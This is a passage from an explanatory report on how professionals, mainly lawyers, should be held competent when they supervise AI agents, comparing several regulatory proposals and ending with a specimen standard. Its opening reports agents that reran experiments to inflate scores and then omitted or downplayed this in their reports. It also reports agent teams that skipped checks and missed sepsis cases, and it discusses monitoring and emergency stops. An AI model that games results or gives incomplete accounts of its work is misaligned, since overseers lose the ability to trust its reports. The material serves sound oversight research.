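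The agents' reports gave a different impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on. Little in the reports was directly untrue, so checking each sentence against the facts would not have exposed the problem.

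Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which undercuts the value of using it. They can't say whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent, but the distinction makes little difference to a supervisor. An agent that reports "I searched the client's files and found no responsive documents" might have searched once, or it might have run six searches, found something awkward in the second and reported the sixth. A supervisor could tell which from the log, but not from the summary. The Epoch researchers found the reruns because they had the transcripts and knew enough about machine learning to see how repeated runs affect a score. A supervisor would also need transcripts and enough knowledge of the work to interpret them.

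### Teams of agents that check less

Firms increasingly split a job among several agents and might expect them to catch one another's mistakes. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed the other eight. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

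Software built by teams of agents missed more sepsis cases than software built by single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent Claude models and 5 or less for two less capable ones. The main reason seems to be diffusion of responsibility. Each agent in a team worked on its own part, so the team was less likely to run the finished software on real patient records, less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem when it noticed. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference between single agents and teams.

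A hospital that had tested the model as a single agent would have wrongly expected a team of the same model to put patients first. This is a problem even if the teams made no mistake, since the instructions also asked them to save money, and they did. The hospital also could not have predicted the size of the change. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

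Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent safety lead, with the power to change any part of the work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the job. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

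The result is a warning for a lawyer who divides discovery among three agents, one to draft, one to calculate deadlines and one to send email. Each agent may do its own part correctly and have a log that shows it. The lawyer needs to know which agent, if any, checks the finished package against the client's file before it goes out, and must do it personally if none does.

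## What a competence standard should require: the main proposals compared

Suppose a lawyer supervises an agent that reads 50,000 of a client's emails for a lawsuit. The agent picks out the emails the other side has asked for, holds back those protected by attorney-client privilege, and prepares the rest for delivery. If it overlooks a privileged email, the other side may read the client's legal advice, and if it overlooks a relevant one, a judge may penalise the client for withholding evidence. The lawyer can't read all 50,000 emails, and no current rule requires anyone to measure how many of the agent's mistakes that lawyer would catch.

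Reformers disagree about what the rules should demand instead. Some want the lawyer to know more about the tool, some want tighter control over the system, and some want to test the reviewer. Others would restrict what professionals may delegate, license the AI or its engineers, or put a specialist in charge. A regulator could combine these proposals, but each has a drawback.

### More knowledge of the tool

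A 2024 opinion from the New York City Bar expects lawyers to understand "to a reasonable degree" how AI works. Warren (2026) argues in *The 'Reasonable Degree' Loophole* that this is too vague to help anyone. Warren, a lawyer, would replace it with a list of things to know, including how a language model differs from a search engine, why it produces plausible falsehoods, why one prompt can lead to different answers, and what happens to client data afterwards. Warren also thinks vagueness leads lawyers to hide their AI use, because those who can't tell what counts as competent won't admit what they don't know.

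A list would be easier to teach and test. But Warren is wrong to suggest that lawyers face a stricter standard in other subjects. The ABA's Model Rule 1.1 requires only the knowledge "reasonably necessary" for the work, whether it concerns AI or a share offering.

A list can also go out of date, or be wrong from the start. Warren's list calls retrieval a potential safe harbour because it forces a model to answer only from chosen documents. But the legal products in the Stanford study used retrieval and still made many errors, so a lawyer who memorised the list might trust such products too much.

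Nor is there good evidence that general AI knowledge helps people catch errors. Planted errors misled even some of the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

One reply is that knowledge of the tool matters most before the agent starts. A lawyer who knows that the agent skips scanned attachments will have a person read them. That lawyer doesn't need to know what "temperature" means (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), although Warren's opening quiz covers it. A rule could therefore require supervisors to know about their particular agent instead of AI in general. The firm would have to update that information after every new version, but the licensing body wouldn't have to rewrite its syllabus.

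### More control over the system

On 10 October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced AI models as insider risks, like employees with access to important systems. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he doesn't think the models are malicious. But any capable insider can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control, and nobody can trace a model's behaviour to a particular piece of code. The company remains responsible despite the vendor's assurances.

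Companies already restrict what powerful employees can access and keep logs of their actions. Nadella wants the same controls for models, placed outside the model. He says an authorised person should always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task", every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter, and no model should check its own work.

For the email review, this might mean that the agent can open only this client's files, can't send anything, and logs each decision about privilege. These limits work even if the lawyer notices nothing wrong. The advice is sound, though Microsoft sells products for managing access and logging activity and would benefit if companies took it.

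Permissions and logs help much less with judgement. If the agent mistakes a privileged email for an ordinary one, it has stayed within its permissions, and the log will show a routine decision. Ma and Nay suggest supervisory agents that watch other AI systems and call in a person. In their example, one agent checks whether a question falls within the area of law that a chat system covers. If it doesn't, a lawyer receives both the question and the system's answer. Other supervisory agents end the conversation when they detect an attack or personal data.

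A supervisory agent could send the lawyer every email that mentions a law firm, but it might miss the same things the first agent misses. Nay runs a company that makes such agents, and a demonstration of four kinds of supervision doesn't show how often each kind fails.

Supporters of system-level oversight can answer that it also includes testing. A firm can run the agent on emails that lawyers have already classified and compare the results. That would expose many errors of judgement before the agent works on a live case, though the firm would still need people to check some of the agent's work afterwards.

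### A test of the reviewer

Airports have long used seeded-error tests. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described plans to insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, so that the Federal Aviation Administration could judge American screening teams by how they responded. Many airports now do this. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat is fake. If it is, the screener inspects the same bag again without the fake threat.

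In the European Union, an aviation security screener whose score falls below a threshold must take extra training. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, which is still in force.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years, to find how many tests it takes to distinguish a good screener from a lucky one. The measure was reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. If the fakes were difficult enough, about 100 tests gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first impression. Experts recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person, and reaching that took 214 tests on average.

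By a standard formula, if a test has reliability *r*, one *k* times as long has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises its reliability to 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82.

Scores also predicted performance against real objects. When testers tried to smuggle weapons and other prohibited items past the screeners, the odds of detection were nearly 50 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the fakes. But screeners caught a smaller share of the smuggled items (79 percent) than of the fakes, so a score of 90 percent on the fakes doesn't mean that a screener will find 90 percent of real threats.

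Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one in six fake threat images, such as a bomb at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The flaws' effect was small. They calculated that without the badly aligned images, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7.

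This method would suit the email review. If the lawyer checks 300 of the agent's decisions a day and 3 percent contain planted errors, they will see nine planted errors a day and reach 200 in about five weeks. The method would suit a lawyer who reviews 40 discovery drafts a month much less well, because at the same rate even 100 planted errors would take about seven years.

People who do less work could take a shared test instead, as some American laboratory staff do. Under eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories*, each person who examines Pap smears (cell samples that can reveal cervical cancer) must pass a test at least once a year. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) sets the pass mark at 90 percent on a ten-slide test. Anyone who fails takes another test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain that person and have someone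 re-examine all their new slides until they pass a 20-slide test.

Ten slides are too few to judge anyone precisely. If every slide were equally hard and counted equally, a reader who got 80 percent right in the long run would have a 38 percent chance of passing, or 61 percent with one retest. A reader who got 95 percent right would fail about 9 percent of the time. A similar test for lawyers would need to be much longer.

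Planting errors in real legal work is also risky, because a fake email could end up in the opponent's hands. The software would have to remove each planted error once the reviewer had dealt with it, as the airport system does, or the firm could use closed files instead. A reviewer could also score perfectly by rejecting everything. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, so a test for professionals should include sound work and count how much of it the reviewer wrongly rejects.

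A harder problem to fix is that testers can plant only the errors they know about. A high score on spotting misread contracts is poor evidence that someone would notice an error nobody has thought of yet. But people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, so planted errors will become more useful for keeping reviewers alert as agents improve and their real mistakes become rarer.

Some reformers would also require regular practice without AI. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) notes that two of the three pilots had flown mainly highly automated Airbuses, and that loss of skill may have been a major cause. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

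The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether doctors lose skill after using AI, so the case for compulsory practice is uncertain. But practice can also test the agent, even if it isn't needed to maintain skill. For example, a lawyer could classify 100 emails before seeing the agent's decisions on the same 100 emails, then compare the two sets.

### Limits on what professionals may delegate

Florida's proposed opinion would reserve depositions, negotiations and other acts of judgement for lawyers. A more general rule would let professionals delegate only work they can verify. The argument for this rule is that professionals who can't tell whether the work is right add no competence by approving it.

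Elish's account of self-driving cars offers some support for dividing work this way. Google changed the direction of its programme after deciding it couldn't reasonably solve the "handoff problem", where the car does the ordinary driving and a person takes over when something difficult happens. A profession might similarly do better to give a whole task to a person or a machine than to have a person half-watch a machine do it.

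Applied strictly, though, a verification rule would forbid much useful work. The only way to confirm that the agent missed nothing in 50,000 emails is to read them all, and tired human reviewers miss things too. No lawyer can verify their own advice on a settlement either. A regulator could require a check with a known error rate instead of certainty. If no such check exists, the client could decide whether to accept the risk.

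Reserving an act for a person may also achieve little. Elish notes that in 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal. A lawyer who approves every privilege decision with one click would be doing much the same. If the agent flags 500 emails as privileged, a lawyer can properly review them in about 17 hours, at two minutes each, but this won't reveal the privileged emails that the agent failed to flag.

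### Licences for AI systems and their engineers

*Licensing AI Agents* (Misra, 2024) proposes licensing the agent itself. A medical board, for instance, would test whether an agent can diagnose diseases, recommend treatments and refer doubtful cases to a person. The agent would keep an audit trail and need to be recertified periodically.

Certifying tools would give small practices an independent measure of how often a tool is wrong, which they can't easily produce themselves. A single test could serve thousands of firms. But the certificate would be less informative after each update, and a product that did well on a regulator's test emails might do badly on a client's slang and code names. The certifier would need to say which version and task it had tested, and each firm would still need to try the tool on its own work.

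Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products. They would undergo standard training, follow mandatory technical and ethical rules, and risk their livelihoods if their work fell below a minimum standard. Sharma cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out in response to COVID-19, some within four weeks. Studies found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some.

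Sharma argues that regulating a finished product comes too late, because inspectors can't see how it works and its faults are hard to correct. Lawsuits against technology companies rarely succeed. An engineer who risked losing a licence could refuse an order to release a product too early.

Bryan Choi, a legal scholar whom Sharma discusses, doubts that AI engineers agree on enough standards to be judged by. Sharma replies that this is a reason to create a profession, since its members would then have to develop standards. That may be right, but the standards would take years to develop. Licensed engineers would also have no control over how a law firm later configured their product.

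### The moral crumple zone

Under Misra's proposal, a licensed professional would remain responsible for everything the certified agent did. Elish's work on accidents gives reason to worry about that arrangement. By certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, but people are bad at taking over suddenly. When a failed handover causes an accident, as with Flight 447, the software has met its standard, so only the pilot is left to blame.

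Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in an important tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's design and maintenance had left the operators with misleading information.

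American law treats pilots similarly. According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), pilots are legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it, and courts have consistently upheld this. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

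Supporters of personal liability usually reply that it keeps somebody careful. A lawyer who could lose their licence has a reason to reject a bad agent, demand enough time for review and read the logs. Without that threat, the firm and the vendor might blame each other. The safety driver in Arizona also had some control over what happened, since investigators concluded that she had been watching her phone.

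Elish's argument is mainly about public blame, so it can hold even when someone is liable. One of the cases shows that blame can fall on the manufacturer. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to its operator that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public heard about it, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software.

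Liability can only deter failures that people are able to prevent. It can make a lawyer check the agent's permissions, but not notice a misclassified email after reading 4,000 others. A federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines weren't working even for fake citations, which any lawyer can check. A fair rule would hold supervisors liable for things they control, such as starting an agent they hadn't tested, and the firm liable if it denied them the time or authority to do the job.

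### A specialist supervisor

A firm could also give one person the knowledge and authority to oversee its agents. Warren argues that a firm can't supervise something it doesn't understand, so it should appoint someone who understands it.

American laboratories that read Pap smears already have a similar role. Under the federal rule reproduced by OMB.report, a technical supervisor sets each reader's maximum daily workload based on that person's measured performance, which includes a recheck of 10 percent of the cases the reader called negative. The supervisor must reassess the limit at least every six months, and nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Under the rule as quoted in ASCT (2012), the 100-slide maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

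Some newer devices pick out the parts of a slide that a person should look at. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that federal regulators allowed up to 200 slides a day with the first such device, in 2003, and 170 with another five years later. Regulators later had laboratories count a slide as half if the reader checks only the selected areas. The American Society of Cytopathology still considered 100 a day far too many and warned that readers might miss more disease. It recommended an average of no more than 70, according to CAP Today. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed a maximum of 80 Pap smears a day.

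According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU instead limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of image inspection at a stretch, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that time. None of the rules described so far for lawyers, physicians, engineers or auditors limits how much AI work one person may review in a day.

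A specialist in a law firm could configure the email agent, plant test errors and set each reviewer's limit. But the specialist may not know the case. If the client's lawyers used the code name "Heron" for a merger, only someone who knew the case would know that an email about Heron might be privileged. The lawyer on the case might also pay less attention because a specialist is involved. The firm would therefore need to write down which decisions each of them makes.

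A sole practitioner can't hire a specialist but could share one with other practitioners. American audit firms are now allowed to assign some quality-control roles to outsiders, and a state bar could let lawyers do the same or run a shared service itself.

### Cost, enforcement and harder work

The proposals differ most in how well they would work once professionals can no longer judge an agent's output directly.

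| Proposal | Cost for a small practice | Ease of enforcement | As outputs become harder to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tool knowledge | Low, but it recurs with each update | Easy to check attendance, hard to check understanding | Helps with setup, does little for review |
| System-level oversight | Moderate, lower if the vendor supplies good controls | Fairly easy, because settings and logs leave evidence | Still limits harmful actions, but not bad advice |
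| Testing reviewers | High alone, moderate with a shared test | Easy once a good test exists | Fails when testers can't recognise the errors either |
| Limits on delegation | No direct cost, but the firm loses savings | Easy for named acts, hard for "verifiable" work | Stays cautious, but forbids more and more useful work |
| Licensing AI or engineers | Probably higher prices | Fewer parties to inspect, but a new regulator to build | Could help most, if the regulator has ways to test the work |
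| Specialist supervisor | High unless shared | Easy to confirm the appointment, harder to judge its effect | Better than a generalist, with the same limits eventually |

For a small practice, technical limits and a shared test would probably give the best protection for the money. A sole practitioner needs only a few minutes to remove an agent's permission to send email. Writing a good test of privilege decisions would take much longer, but a bar association could do that once for all its members.

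A regulator could check an AI agent's settings to enforce a ban on sending documents without approval. To enforce a duty to exercise "appropriate judgement", it would have to reconstruct what a lawyer was thinking, usually after something had gone wrong.

### A specimen standard for the email review

The following illustrative standard covers a lawyer who supervises a document-review agent. No regulator has adopted it, and the numbers would need testing.

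| Clause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Before the agent starts, the supervisor records what it can open, change and send, and which documents it reads badly. | Mostly reasoning from how agents fail. No trial shows that this knowledge improves detection. |
| 2. The agent has no technical means of sending documents outside the firm. A lawyer approves each delivery. | Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, so an approval prompt alone is weak protection. |
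| 3. A named person can stop the agent mid-task by means outside the agent, and has practised doing so. | Nadella's argument, and Knight Capital, where staff with authority made the fault worse. |
| 4. The supervisor checks a random sample of the emails the agent rejected, and searches separately for errors a sample would miss. The supervisor repeats both after any change of model. | Sampling arithmetic, which needs the reviewer's detection rate. |
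| 5. Each reviewer faces at least 200 planted errors a year, mixed with sound decisions. A low score leads to training and a second reviewer. | Buser and colleagues' results for airport screeners. No comparable study of lawyers. |
| 6. The firm sets each reviewer's daily limit from those scores and reconsiders it every six months. | The Pap smear rules are a precedent. Anthropic's testers also became less careful as prompts accumulated. |
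| 7. Every three months, each reviewer classifies 100 emails before seeing the agent's decisions. | Weak. Studies of deskilling conflict, though committing to an answer first has sometimes reduced automation bias. |
| 8. The supervisor answers for clauses 1 to 4. The firm answers for clauses 5 to 7, and for giving the supervisor enough time and authority. | Elish's accident cases, which support an argument about fairness and don't measure whether the rule works. |

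Suppose the agent marks 6,000 of the 50,000 emails for delivery, withholds 500 as privileged and rejects 43,500 as irrelevant. The lawyer catches 80 percent of planted errors, so to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the rejections are wrong, the lawyer needs to check about 375 rejected emails and find no errors. At a minute each, that takes a little over six hours. Up to 435 relevant emails could still be missing, so the lawyer has to decide whether to accept that in this case or check more.

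The 6,000 emails awaiting delivery need a different check. If one of them is privileged, a random sample of 375 would include it only about 6 percent of the time. Searching for the names of the client's lawyers and code names like Heron would be a much better use of time. In an American federal court, the lawyer can also ask the judge for an order that accidental disclosure won't waive privilege. The opponent would then have to return the email, but might already have read it.

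Clause 5 would be the hardest for a sole practitioner to meet. A shared test with 200 errors and 200 sound decisions would take nearly seven hours at a minute each. It would also be easier than daily work, because half its items would be wrong and people are more likely to miss errors when they are rare. A more realistic test, in which 3 percent of the decisions were wrong, would need about 6,700 items to include 200 errors and would take more than 110 hours. A bar association would have to settle for something in between and treat the scores as rough.
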